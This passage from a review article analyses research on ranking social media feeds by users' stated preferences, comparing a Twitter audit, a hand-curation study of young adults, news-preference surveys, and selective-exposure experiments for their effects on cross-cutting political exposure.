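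The earlier version warned that stated preferences might reinforce "echo chambers". The abstract in *PNAS Nexus* uses "proattitudinal content" instead, meaning content that matches the reader's views. The newer wording fits the evidence better, since data from one app can't show that an echo chamber exists.

### Breaking ties against hostility

The three-point scale produced many ties. Participants said yes to 63% of the tweets in their chronological feeds and 65% of those in their engagement feeds. In a pool of 17 or 18 tweets, that is about eleven yeses for ten places. For many participants, the ranking therefore removed the tweets they had rejected or felt indifferent about and then picked at random from the rest.

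In their variant, Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets with the same score by subtracting half a point from any tweet that expressed out-group animosity, whichever side it attacked. If the reader wanted a hostile tweet, its score fell from 1 to 0.5, which put it behind the wanted tweets that weren't hostile but ahead of those the reader was indifferent about.

Suppose a reader judges 18 tweets and says yes to 13, including 4 hostile ones. Random tie-breaking fills the ten places from those 13 and picks about 3 hostile tweets on average. The penalty puts the 9 peaceful tweets first and leaves one place for a hostile one. The reader said yes to all ten tweets in either case, so stated satisfaction is the same. If the reader had said yes to only 8 tweets, both methods would show all 8, and the penalty would affect only the last two places.

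In the actual data, the penalty cut tweets attacking the reader's out-group from 33% of political tweets to 17%. The average preference score was 0.892 without the penalty and 0.896 with it, on a scale where 1 means the reader wanted every tweet. The feed with the penalty was also less partisan and less hostile than the chronological feed. Readers felt slightly better about the other side after reading tweets from the feed with the penalty than after reading those from the chronological feed.

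The rule occasionally did slightly more than break ties. A quoted tweet and its quotation could average 0.5, the same score as a hostile tweet that the reader wanted, and a random draw then decided between them. The satisfaction scores suggest that this made no practical difference.

The variant avoided the increase in own-side tweets that the plain stated-preference ranking had produced. It demoted attacks, many of which came from the reader's own side, but did not specifically promote opposing tweets. An opposing tweet gained a place only if it contained no attack and the reader had rated it as highly as the tweet it replaced. A designer who wanted more cross-cutting exposure could break ties in favour of opposing tweets, but this would work only if readers had said they wanted some of them.

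On a full-sized platform, the tie-break could matter more than the stated preference. If users would say yes to 64% of some 1,700 candidate posts, they would approve of more than a thousand, but a session has room for perhaps thirty. The platform would need another way to choose among the approved posts. If it used predicted engagement, the result would be an engagement-ranked feed with the unwanted posts removed. A finer scale, such as a rating from 0 to 100, would leave fewer ties, and reducing hostility might then lower satisfaction somewhat.

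### Few opponents in a small pool

The stated-preference timeline kept more than half of the available tweets, so it could not differ much from the feeds it drew on. Those feeds also contained very few opposing tweets. The average partisanship scores imply that about 21% of tweets in the chronological feeds and 24% in the engagement feeds were political. If 11% and 16% of those political tweets, respectively, came from the other side, ten-tweet feeds contained on average about 0.2 opposing tweets when chronological and 0.4 when ranked by engagement.

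A participant's whole pool therefore contained about 0.6 opposing tweets on average. At least four in ten pools must have had none, so no ranking could have changed cross-cutting exposure for those participants. The finding that stated-preference ranking reduces this exposure rests on roughly a thousand appearances of opposing tweets across all 1,730 responses, which is enough to detect a pattern but is a small sample of what the other side posts.

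The opposing tweets were probably an unflattering sample as well. Milli and colleagues suspected that the pool held few civil tweets from opponents, and their figures support this. Between 44% and 46% of political tweets in the engagement feed expressed out-group animosity, depending on the version of the analysis. If 34% attacked the reader's opponents, the other 10–12% attacked the reader's own side. Only 16% of political tweets came from opponents, so roughly 60–75% of opponents' political tweets attacked the reader's side.

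Many of the opposing tweets that participants said they didn't want were therefore insults. But hostility alone can't explain their answers, because about two-thirds of the own-side tweets in the engagement feed were hostile too, and the stated-preference ranking hardly reduced attacks on the other side. Participants may have objected to the other side's politics or simply to being the target. The data contain too few civil opposing tweets to distinguish between these explanations.

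In terms of the exposure formula, the re-ranking picked opposing tweets at less than about 0.8 times the rate of own-side tweets. A full-sized pool could raise that ratio by including more civil tweets from the other side, or lower it by letting the re-ranking be more selective. Kim and colleagues did not find that choosing by hand narrowed the political mix, but their participants chose from a different pool.

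### The people, the month and the questionnaire

About 77% of the participants leaned left, and only 188 leaned right. Participants were younger than regular Twitter users in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, and more of them identified as Democrats (56% compared with 43%). The chronological feeds of right-leaning participants contained more than twice the share of opposing tweets that left-leaning participants saw, so a stated-preference ranking had more to remove. An average dominated by left-leaning users is therefore a poor guide to how the ranking would affect the others.

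Many participants also had weak political attachments or little interest in debate. About a quarter called themselves moderate, so the researchers asked which way they leaned and assigned them to that side. When asked for their main reason for using Twitter, 49% of participants chose entertainment and 2% chose seeing different points of view. People who came to Twitter for political argument might have answered differently.

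February 2023 was also an unusual month on Twitter. The news site Platformer reported that the company had changed its code to boost the tweets of its owner, Elon Musk, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues found Musk's tweets far more often than any other account's in the engagement feeds. They appeared 1,387 times there, or about eight times for every ten feeds, compared with 151 times in the chronological feeds.

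This could have affected the comparison between rankings. Musk's tweets were about twice as common in the engagement feeds as political tweets from the reader's out-group. If left-leaning readers took even a quarter of Musk's tweets for right-wing politics, his tweets alone could account for most of the extra opposing tweets those readers saw. Some of the fall in cross-cutting exposure under stated preferences would then reflect people not wanting to see one heavily promoted account, rather than a general wish to avoid conservatives.

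The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. Before participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them, they had classified it as left or right and reported how it made them feel about each side. This could have made them answer more as partisans than they would have while scrolling, or more reflectively, as advocates of stated preferences hope. The study had no group that answered the preference question first.

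Other checks are more reassuring. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' politics and emotions, and the results were qualitatively similar to those from the readers' own labels. The effects of the engagement feed also held when the researchers used only the first five tweets of each timeline instead of the first ten.

The stated-preference analysis was exploratory, so its smaller effects deserve some caution. The new timeline had slightly more partisanship and animosity than the chronological feed, but these differences, about 0.04 SD each, could easily be chance. Its differences from the engagement feed are much larger. The method was also simple, with an obvious scoring rule and the same feed length as the other timelines, which left little room to try variations until one produced a result. A bigger limitation is that the study compares feeds at a single moment,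 so it can't show how people's follows or wishes would change over months of use.

### Why Facebook gave the opposite result

Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group. On Twitter, however, Milli and colleagues found that it increased users' exposure to their own political group. They suggest that people may still endorse a preference for their own political side after reflection.

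The two studies also had different results for engagement ranking itself. On Twitter it raised the out-group's share of political tweets above the chronological level, while on Facebook it favoured the in-group. The Facebook feed that Agan and colleagues studied ranked friends' posts, whereas 43% of the tweets in Twitter's engagement feeds came from accounts the reader did not follow. Twitter also reportedly gave replies heavy weight, which may have moved posts that annoyed readers higher in the feed. The results may therefore differ partly because the two platforms counted different things as engagement and had different people's posts to rank.

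Another possible explanation is that users turned down opposing tweets because of what the tweets said, without any settled wish to avoid people who hold those views. Most of the opposing tweets in the Twitter engagement feeds attacked the reader's side, whereas a Hindu friend's holiday photo doesn't attack a Muslim reader. In a pool with plenty of civil opposing posts, stated-preference ranking would still reduce cross-cutting exposure if people prefer their own side on reflection, but most of the reduction would disappear if they were mainly rejecting attacks on their side.

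## The curation study: young adults build a feed by hand

Kim and colleagues asked participants to build a feed by hand from a pool of news posts chosen to include the left, the right and neither. Participants in the Twitter audit, by contrast, had few opposing tweets to choose from. The hand-built feeds were about as evenly mixed as a feed that ranked the same posts by popularity, and the researchers concluded that following stated preferences does not necessarily lead to echo chambers. They posted the paper in April 2026, and that year's conference on computer-supported cooperative work accepted it, according to the University of Maryland's *New Findings on Stated vs Revealed Preferences in Social Media*.

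### Selecting people with a gap

The researchers recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They collected data in October and December 2024, before and after the US presidential election. Participants had to use social media for news at least a few times a week.

Each participant first took a survey that measured revealed and stated preferences separately. For revealed preferences, they had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they naturally would. For stated preferences, they divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. Each set contained two science posts and one post each of trustworthy news, untrustworthy news, fact-checking, conspiracy theory, fiercely pro-Democratic content and fiercely pro-Republican content.

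Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone engaged with a type of low-quality post but gave that type one coin or none. For example, a person had a gap if they liked the conspiracy post during the minute of scrolling and later gave the conspiracy category no coins. The researchers interviewed only people with a gap, to learn how they understood it. Of the 48 people who started the survey, 28 qualified and agreed to an interview, 21 completed one, and the researchers analyzed 20 of those interviews.

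These 20 participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with them more. The selection rule makes this result nearly inevitable, and Kim and colleagues say they were not trying to prove that the gap exists. The rule matters more for the question of echo chambers, because a committed partisan who clicks on their own side's angriest posts and also spends coins on them might show no gap, and so would have been excluded. But the researchers excluded only four people for lacking a gap, and some of them may have ignored the low-quality posts.

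The final sample had eight Democrats, four Republicans, six independents and two people with another affiliation. These proportions are close to those for the same age group in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. Still, four Republicans are too few to show what young Republicans want.

### A feed for an invented user

The interviews took about an hour over Zoom. Participants chose one of three invented users, or personas: a liberal Democratic activist aged 24, an undecided "free thinker" aged 18, or a conservative Republican aged 21. They described the values that should guide this person's ideal feed. Then, acting as a recommendation system's designer, they ranked posts and discarded the ones they didn't want, explaining their choices aloud.

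Everyone worked from the same 15 real Facebook posts, whose types matched those in the survey. Kim and colleagues give *The New York Times*, CNN, NBC News and Fox News as examples of trustworthy sources, and Breitbart and Daily Kos as examples of untrustworthy ones. Four randomly chosen posts were labeled as liked or reposted by a friend or a student group.

After finishing their feeds, participants compared them with an "engagement-max" feed, which ranked the same 15 posts by the total engagement the originals had received on Facebook. Every participant saw the same order whichever persona they had chosen, so this feed is closer to a list of the most popular posts than to a platform's personalised ranking.

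### Measuring overlap and political mix

The researchers compared the two kinds of feed using rank-biased overlap, a measure that Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (2010). It runs from 0 for lists with no items in common to 1 for identical lists, and it gives more weight to agreement near the top.

To calculate it, take the top post of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and at each depth find the share of posts that the lists have in common. Suppose the engagement feed runs A, B, C, D and a participant's feed runs C, A, E, B. The top posts differ, so agreement at depth one is 0. The top two share A, which gives 1/2. The top three share A and C, which gives 2/3, and the top four share A, B and C, which gives 3/4. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these figures:

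$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the agreement at depth $d$, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink with depth. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) calls $p$ the persistence. With $p=0.5$, the first two depths have 50% and 25% of the total weight. With $p=0.9$, they have 10% and 9%, so posts further down matter much more.

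Rank-biased overlap contains no information about politics. If one feed opens with Breitbart and Daily Kos and another opens with Fox News and CNN, their top twos have no overlap, although each has one source from either side. Kim and colleagues therefore also scored the content of the top $k$ posts in each feed, for each value of $k$:

- Ideological slant is the average of −1 for each pro-Democratic source, 0 for each neutral one and +1 for each pro-Republican one, using classifications from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.
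- "Cross-cutting exposure" is, despite its name, a score for viewpoint balance, from 0 to 1.
- Trustworthiness is the average rating from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sources from 0 to 100.
- Credibility is the average of Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, with 1 for high, 0.5 for medium and 0 for low.

### What the curated feeds contained

The curated feeds overlapped less with the engagement feed than random selections of the same posts did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01). Cohen's d was −0.669, so the average curated feed scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average random one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a curated feed would have lower overlap than a random selection about 68% of the time. Participants therefore tended to move down or discard the posts ranked highest by popularity, rather than just ignoring popularity.

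The top posts in the feeds young adults curated had much higher trustworthiness and credibility scores than the top posts in the engagement feed. The gap closed further down the list because both feeds drew on the same 15 posts.

The curated feeds leaned left and the engagement feed leaned right. Kim and colleagues attribute the curated feeds' slant to the participants' politics, but a preference for reliable sources could also have produced it. The researchers name four trustworthy outlets: *The New York Times*, CNN, NBC News and Fox News. If the first three count as left and Fox News as right, someone who cared only about reliability might build a left-leaning feed. The researchers also don't report results separately for each persona, so it is unclear how much of the slant came from people building feeds for the liberal activist.

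The curated feeds and the engagement feed scored similarly on cross-cutting exposure, but participants saw them very differently. They called the engagement feed biased and one-sided, and one said that it offered no alternative perspective. They may have been reacting to its rightward lean or to hostile posts near the top, neither of which the score measures. The name "engagement-max" may also have encouraged them to find fault with it. The name could have affected their reports of satisfaction too, as could the twenty minutes they had just spent making their own feed.

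### Weighing diversity against relevance

Participants discussed balance and accuracy more than any other values. Eleven of the 20 mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, nine mentioned educational value, seven relevance and five entertainment. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the persona would not be "constantly bombarded with one kind of content". Another wanted the persona to see opposing views and not assume that their own side could do no wrong.

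People also removed political posts because they wanted a balanced feed. One participant discarded a post because it favoured one party. If people discard the most partisan posts from both sides, the remaining feed can score high on balance but contain very little politics, so readers would see few posts from their political opponents.

Participants also weighed diversity against other values. One disliked posts that told readers they were wrong, but included some in case the persona was independent and wanted to see both sides. Another hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties. A third welcomed some entertainment, but not posts that were "throwing insults back and forth". Choosing relevant posts sometimes reduced diversity, because participants discarded those they thought the persona wouldn't care about. They also prioritized posts that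 the persona's friends had liked. On a real platform, where people's friends often share their politics, that habit could narrow the feed.

Several participants tried to set their own politics aside. One liberal participant said they would not exclude a post just because it came from a conservative source, since they were building the feed for someone else. This approach is fair-minded, but it shows that the participant treated the persona's feed differently from their own.

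Two participants deliberately thought like a social media company and chose posts that would keep the persona on the site. Two others wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know the news outlets well enough to build one, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Three of these four were Republicans, so only one Republican in the study succeeded in curating by stated values. The analysis includes all 20 participants. The four exceptions would have made the curated feeds more like the engagement feed, so they probably weakened the result on overlap, but they may have contributed to the similar scores for political mix.

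### Does the balance score rule out echo chambers?

Kim and colleagues say the engagement feed was mixed because they had deliberately included various political perspectives in the pool, so reordering the posts by engagement inevitably left some of each. They say the curated feeds were mixed because participants wanted to see diverse perspectives. But the curated feeds came from the same pool, so the first explanation applies to them as well.

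Some of the balance in the curated feeds could have come from the pool itself. Suppose that five of the 15 posts leaned left, five leaned right and five were neutral. On the simple balance index, where 1 is an even split, five posts picked at random would score 0.62 on average, and ten would score 0.81. A feed with twice as many posts from one side as from the other scores 0.67. The researchers compared curated feeds with random ones for overlap but not for political mix, so the balance scores can't be used to tell whether participants sought out variety or just didn't remove it.

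The small sample adds to this uncertainty. If balance varied as much among curated feeds as it does among random sets of five, the average for 20 feeds would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.15, so a moderate loss of balance could go undetected.

A more serious problem is that the score ignores the reader's own side, so two feeds that lean in opposite directions can score the same:

| Political posts in the feed | Ideological slant | Balance index | Cross-cutting exposure of a liberal | Cross-cutting exposure of a conservative |
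|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 left, 4 right | +0.33 | 0.67 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 left, 2 right | −0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but the first row leans right, as the engagement feed did, and the second leans left, as the curated feeds did. Moving from the first feed to the second halves cross-cutting exposure for a liberal reader and doubles it for a conservative, while the balance score stays the same. The study's similar scores are therefore compatible with a large loss of opposing posts for left-leaning readers, who outnumbered right-leaning ones among the participants. Cross-cutting exposure is not clearly defined for participants who curated for the undecided persona, because that persona has no opposing side.

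Coding slant by source adds more error. If Fox News is coded as pro-Republican, so is every report it publishes, including one about a hurricane or one that embarrasses a Republican. A feed could therefore have a balanced mix of outlets without a balanced mix of views in its posts.

The interview may also have encouraged balance. According to the published protocol, interviewers discussed values "such as relevance, diversity, trustworthiness, educational value" with participants before curation. The shared screen then displayed each participant's chosen values while they arranged the posts. In its written description, the undecided persona shared news from different sources and was open to dialogue across political lines, so a participant who followed the description closely would have built a mixed feed.

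The researchers used personas to keep people from giving answers that would make them look good. That probably worked for some answers, such as those admitting a taste for gossip. But people asked what someone else ought to see may describe good habits that aren't their own. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may have distanced participants from how they think about their own feeds. They also caution that the simplified task does not directly show how people behave on real platforms, that the results may not hold for other age groups, and that the large share of independents (30%) may have contributed to the political mix.

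Some evidence suggests that the curated feeds reflected participants' own wishes. Each participant allocated coins to describe their own ideal feed, and the researchers turned each allocation into a ranked list of content types. These lists resembled the curated feeds more than they resembled the engagement feed. This supports the finding about quality, but it doesn't show separately whether people wanted the same political mix for themselves as for the persona.

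The conclusion that stated preferences do not *necessarily* produce echo chambers holds despite these objections, because it is a weak claim. Participants were free to discard every post from one side, and on average they did not. This result counts against the view that people shut out their opponents whenever they can, but it is little evidence for the researchers' stronger suggestion that ranking by stated preferences could naturally encourage exposure to a broader range of views.

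### Side by side with the Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues found that stated-preference ranking reduced the share of tweets from the other side. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Milli and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 17 or 18 tweets from the participant's own timelines, few of them from the other side | 15 Facebook posts that the researchers picked to span left, right and neutral |
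| Chooser | 806 Twitter users choosing for themselves | 20 young adults choosing for an invented user |
| Task | Answer yes, no or indifferent to each tweet; software builds the feed | Name some values, then arrange and discard posts by hand |
| Political label | The participant's judgment of each tweet | A website's rating of each source |
| Measure | Share of political tweets from the reader's other side | Evenness of the mix, whoever the reader is |
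| Baseline | Twitter's personalised ranking and a chronological feed | One popularity ranking for everybody |

The choice of measure could explain much of the disagreement. If the curation study had measured exposure to the opposing side, it might have found a decline for liberals, as the Twitter audit did for its mostly left-leaning sample. But the Twitter data would still show a decline on the balance index. Own-side tweets made up 50% of political tweets in the engagement feed and opposing tweets made up 16%, which gives an index of about 0.48. In the stated-preference feed, the index falls below about 0.36.

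The pool could explain the rest even if people in both studies wanted the same thing. On Twitter, the re-ranking picked opposing tweets at somewhat less than 0.8 times the rate of own-side tweets. A ratio of 0.8 applied to a pool split evenly between left and right would produce a feed that is 44% cross-cutting, with a balance index of 0.89. A preference that leaves a Twitter user with almost no opposing tweets could therefore look like a preference for balance in the curation study.

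The pools also differed in the kinds of opposing views they offered. A participant in the curation study who wanted a conservative voice could pick Fox News and discard the angrier partisan pages. Few of the opposing tweets on Twitter were civil, so someone who wanted the same thing there often had no suitable tweet to say yes to.

The difference between the tasks would matter even with identical pools. Someone arranging a whole feed can decide to include two conservative posts among ten. Someone answering questions about single tweets can't express that wish, because each answer concerns one tweet and the software adds up the scores. Suppose a liberal mildly prefers each liberal post to each conservative one but wants a few conservative posts for variety. That person would build a mixed feed by hand, but ranking by separate answers would fill the feed with liberal posts. Kim and colleagues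 found that participants reasoned about the feed as a whole. They recommend collecting preferences at that level, through sliders for values such as diversity or through plain-language requests that a language model turns into a ranking. One participant proposed a dial to set how varied the feed should be.

Participants in the curation study were choosing for someone else, which probably also made their feeds more balanced. *News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with a news app, found that a significant fraction of people who customised their own news wanted it politically aligned, although most wanted less opinion and more facts.

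The effect of the different baselines is harder to predict. Personalisation could have made the curation study's engagement feed more one-sided, which would have made the curated feeds look more diverse by comparison. It could also have made the engagement feed less one-sided. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X reply to posts that conflict with their values and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. A hand-built feed might well contain fewer posts from political opponents than a feed like that.

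A fairly simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could take a politically balanced pool of posts, ask people whether they themselves want to see each one, and measure how many of the chosen posts come from the other side. If the share were around 44%, the scarcity of opposing tweets on Twitter would be enough to explain the disagreement. A much lower share would suggest that participants in the curation study included more opposing posts because they were building a feed for somebody else, or because they could see the whole feed as they built it. Asking some people to judge single posts and others to arrange a whole feed for themselves would distinguish these two possibilities.

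## Surveys and choice experiments: do people ask for opposing views?

Kim and colleagues found that participants who built feeds by hand said they wanted politically diverse perspectives. In a study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter users who judged one tweet at a time were less willing to see tweets from the other side. Surveys and choice experiments with other samples show a similar split. People mostly favour neutral sources or a range of views when asked about news in general, but they tend to pick their own side's articles or arguments when asked to choose between particular ones.

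### What people want platforms to amplify

In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues (2023) surveyed 511 Americans who matched the population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. The researchers asked which kinds of content go viral on social media and which should. Respondents thought that divisive content, moral outrage and misinformation go viral but shouldn't. They thought that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but doesn't. Rathje said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Guilty as Charged* that these gaps were very large and that Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers.

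These categories describe tone and quality, so the answers don't show whether people want posts from the other party. We can use figures from the Twitter audit to estimate roughly what would happen if a platform acted on those answers. Out of every 100 political tweets in the engagement feeds, about 50 came from the reader's own side, 34 were moderate and 16 came from the other side. Suppose the platform removed every hostile tweet, and all the attacks on each side came from the other. That would leave about 16 own-side tweets, 34 moderate ones and 4 to 6 opposing ones. The ratio of opposing to own-side tweets would stay about the same, but cross-cutting exposure would fall from 16% to between 7% and 11%, because most of the remaining tweets would be moderate.

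When a survey question uses the word "viral", people also have to judge what everyone should see. Facebook once tested a ranking based on this kind of judgment, according to Rathje's account of reporting in *The New York Times*. The company asked users which posts were "bad for the world", trained a model to predict their answers and moved such posts down. *Changing the incentive structure of social media may reduce online proxy failure* (Robertson, del Rosario and colleagues, 2023), which Rathje co-wrote, proposes giving users' expressed preferences more weight in ranking. Those preferences could be what people want in their own feeds or what they think society should see, and the two might produce different feeds.

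### Neutral, like-minded or challenging news

The polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) and asked whether they preferred news from sources that share their point of view, challenge it or have no particular point of view. The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* reports that 45% preferred sources with no particular point of view, 22% sources that shared theirs and 15% sources that challenged it.

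Few people put opposing views first, but most didn't put their own side first either. The question offered no option for a mix of left and right, so people who wanted a mix may have chosen the neutral option. A feed of neutral sources isn't an echo chamber, but it doesn't provide much cross-cutting exposure.

If a platform gave each person only the kind of news they picked, 22% of all respondents would see only their own side and 15% would see only the other side. Average cross-cutting exposure across these two groups would be about 41%, even though nobody in them would see a mix.

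Answers varied a good deal by country. In 24 markets, at least half of respondents preferred sources without a point of view, and in 16 more a plurality did. In seven of the remaining eight, including several large countries in the Global South, respondents most often preferred news that shared their view. The pattern has been fairly stable. Across the 40 markets the institute surveyed in both 2020 and 2026, the share preferring like-minded news fell by 4 percentage points, even though more people in 33 of them came to rely on social media as their main news source.

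People who prefer like-minded news are also more likely to share and comment on news online, so their tastes carry extra weight in an engagement ranking. Asking a random sample of users what they want would give each person equal weight.

A question from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, drew more support for political variety. *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 3,560 US adults about which news habits are important for people to have. In every age group, about half or more said it was extremely or very important to get news from sources with a range of political views. The overall figure was 52%, according to *Fact-Check the News You’re Getting, Question Major Media Reports, Americans Agree*, an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters.

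The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone could think a range of sources is important and still like neutral news best. People may also want a range of sources mainly to check facts. One man in a Pew focus group said he used sources "on every side" to make sure the facts matched. That is a reason to read left-wing and right-wing reports of the same event, but not necessarily to read the other side's opinions, which make up much of the politics on social media. Only 21% of Americans told Pew they mostly seek out opinions on issues or events, while 64% said they mostly happen upon them.

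People can want to see a variety of views and also want to find people who agree with them. In a February 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 15% of respondents said finding people who share their views about important issues was very important, and another 35% said it was somewhat important. A platform that asked users only about variety could build a very different feed from one that asked only about finding like-minded people.

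### Seeking agreement without avoiding challenge

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that fits one's views. People may do this because they like agreement, dislike disagreement or both. In *Echo chambers online?*, Garrett (2009) tried to separate these two motives by studying 727 readers of two partisan news sites, the left-wing AlterNet and the right-wing WorldNetDaily.

Participants chose an issue that interested them: gay marriage, social security reform or civil liberties. They then saw the headline, source and a two-line excerpt for each of five recent stories and ticked as many as they wanted to read. On separate scales from 2 to 10, they rated how likely each story was to support their opinion and how likely it was to challenge it. They then had 15 minutes to read stories they had ticked, while software recorded how long they kept each one open.

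Participants ticked 58% of the stories. Each extra point of expected support multiplied the odds of ticking a story by about 1.28, while each extra point of expected challenge multiplied them by about 0.94, a smaller effect that was only marginally significant. Once people had opened a story, each extra point of challenge went with about 9% more reading time, compared with 2% for each point of support. Garrett suggests that people may read opposing arguments closely to find flaws in them.

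Garrett found little evidence that people would use the internet to build echo chambers, however much control they had. But Garrett also warned about services that infer users' political preferences and leave out divergent views. On such services, Garrett expected users' strong interest in agreement to outweigh their weaker interest in other perspectives.

The coefficients show why this could happen on social media. A news story can both support and challenge a reader's views, while a post usually takes one side. By a rough calculation, a typical participant, who ticks 58% of stories, would tick about 83% of those with the most support and least challenge, and about 29% of those with the least support and most challenge. In the exposure formula, this makes $w$ about 0.35, so a balanced pool would produce a feed that is 26% cross-cutting. Removing the aversion to challenge entirely would raise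 $w$ only to about 0.42 and cross-cutting exposure to 29%, so people who don't avoid their opponents can still get a one-sided feed if they say yes to their allies much more often.

This calculation probably overstates the effect for most people. Garrett recruited from partisan sites, and three-fifths of the participants called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share. They also rated the stories after choosing them, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

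Seeking agreeable sources and avoiding opposing ones also appear to be separate habits outside the experiment. A later survey by Garrett, Carnahan and Lynch (2013, *Americans don’t live in partisan news echo chambers*) found that people who use sources sharing their views are also more likely to use sources from the other side.

### Giving up money to avoid the other side

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, found stronger signs of avoidance. They told 202 Americans to expect eight statements arguing against their own view of same-sex marriage and entry into a draw for $10. Participants could instead read eight statements supporting their view and enter a draw for $7. Some 63% chose the supporting statements, including 64% of those who supported same-sex marriage and 61% of those who opposed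 it. In a repeat with 245 people, 62% did so.

The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. The researchers didn't tell participants the odds of winning, but if one person in 202 won, the extra $3 was worth about 1.5 cents to each entrant. Frimer and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't include neutral statements for comparison, so participants might have chosen their own side's statements because they liked agreement rather than because they disliked the alternative. And everyone had to choose one side or the other, whereas Garrett's participants could tick every story.

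In a study that bears more directly on avoidance, Frimer and colleagues asked voters before Canada's 2015 election how interested they were in hearing why people supported the Conservatives or the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP). Supporters of both parties were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side. NDP supporters were also less interested than undecided voters in hearing from Conservatives, which suggests avoidance, but Conservatives were about as interested as undecided voters in hearing from the NDP.

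A further study in May 2016 asked 190 Americans about seven political issues and candidates. The scale ran from −100 for very uninterested to 100 for very interested. Here are some of the average ratings:

| Group | Interest in hearing from own side | Interest in hearing from other side |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 65 | 20 |
| Trump opponents | 21 | −29 |
| Sanders supporters | 35 | 14 |
| People who accept human-caused climate change | 43 | −3 |
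| Supporters of gun restrictions | 27 | −2 |
| Opponents of abortion | 29 | −3 |

Trump supporters had one of the largest gaps between the two ratings, yet on average they were interested in hearing from Trump's opponents. Many would presumably say yes if a platform asked whether they were willing to see such posts, but they might see few of them if it put the posts they most wanted first. Several other groups were close to neutral about the other side, and individual answers varied widely within every group.

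Choices alone can't show why people prefer their own side. Metzger and colleagues point out that earlier studies often attributed this preference to discomfort with opposing views without measuring whether readers felt any. Frimer and colleagues asked 236 people what they expected to happen if someone explained a view on same-sex marriage to them. Those with less interest in the other side expected to feel angrier and to make more effort, and some also expected a fight or damage to the relationship. These concerns may apply less to reading a calm article than to arguing with a person. They are also expectations, so they don't show how people would have felt afterwards.

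Some of the preference may not be specifically political. In a follow-up, people also preferred to hear from those who shared their taste in soft drinks, seasons or airplane seats.

### Political stance, position and popularity

People choosing from a real feed can also see an article's position and how many others liked it. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that separates these influences, by some of the researchers who had tested popularity rankings on people. In the experiment, 370 Americans each chose one article to read on each of four topics, making 1,480 choices.

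As in the group's earlier experiment, each list had ten articles about one event, spread evenly from extreme left to extreme right. Participants saw the headlines in random order, each with a label of left, center or right, but not the news outlets. In March 2026, 166 participants saw no engagement counts. In September, 204 others saw like and share counts that the researchers had assigned at random, from a few up to around a thousand.

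The researchers' model gives every article a score for each user:

$$U=\alpha_{s_u,s_n}+\beta(10-r)+\gamma\ln e$$

The first term is how much users with stance $s_u$ like articles with stance $s_n$. The second depends on the article's position $r$, where 1 is the top, and the third on its displayed likes or shares $e$. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 likes to 100 adds as much to the score as going from 100 to 1,000. When the counts are hidden, the third term is zero. The probability that a user clicks on an article is $\exp(U)$ for that article divided by the sum of $\exp(U)$ over all ten articles.

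Engagement counts, stance and position all significantly improved the model's fit to the combined data. Engagement counts mattered on every topic, but stance had no significant effect for immigration, and position had none for climate change. In tests on participants not used to fit the model, engagement counts alone predicted clicks better than stance alone or position alone, and all three together predicted them best.

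The effects of position and popularity were large:

| Change to an article | Predicted click probability before | Predicted click probability after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from bottom to top | 3.5–7.7% | 9.2–18.9% | 141–162% |
| Given the highest counts instead of the lowest | 3.9–8.4% | 12.5–24.4% | 158–268% |

The ranges cover the middle half of the lists that participants saw. Actual clicks followed the same pattern. Articles with the fewest likes got 7.2% of clicks, compared with 21% for those with the most.

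The paper gives no single effect size for stance, which the model represents with 20 parameters. In the earlier experiment, people at the political extremes clicked on articles matching their position about 1.5 times as often as chance, so a large difference in likes may matter more than a match in politics. D'Ignazi and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Messing and Westwood in which showing likes and shares reduced selective exposure to chance levels.

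The result for immigration doesn't show that people were indifferent to politics on that topic, because the analysis had only 332 choices per topic, and a test of 20 parameters can easily miss a moderate preference in so few. The researchers also recruited the two groups six months apart, so the experiment shows the effect of larger counts but not the effect of displaying counts at all.

Popular opposing articles can therefore attract readers whose politics alone would not lead them to click. But the researchers assigned the counts at random, whereas on a real platform a post's likes may come mostly from the reader's allies and make the reader more likely to choose articles from their own side. Like counts could also affect stated preferences. If a platform asks users whether they want more posts like one with 1,000 likes, some may say yes because of the number, so it would be safer to hide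 the counts and randomise the order when asking.

### Why general and specific questions get different answers

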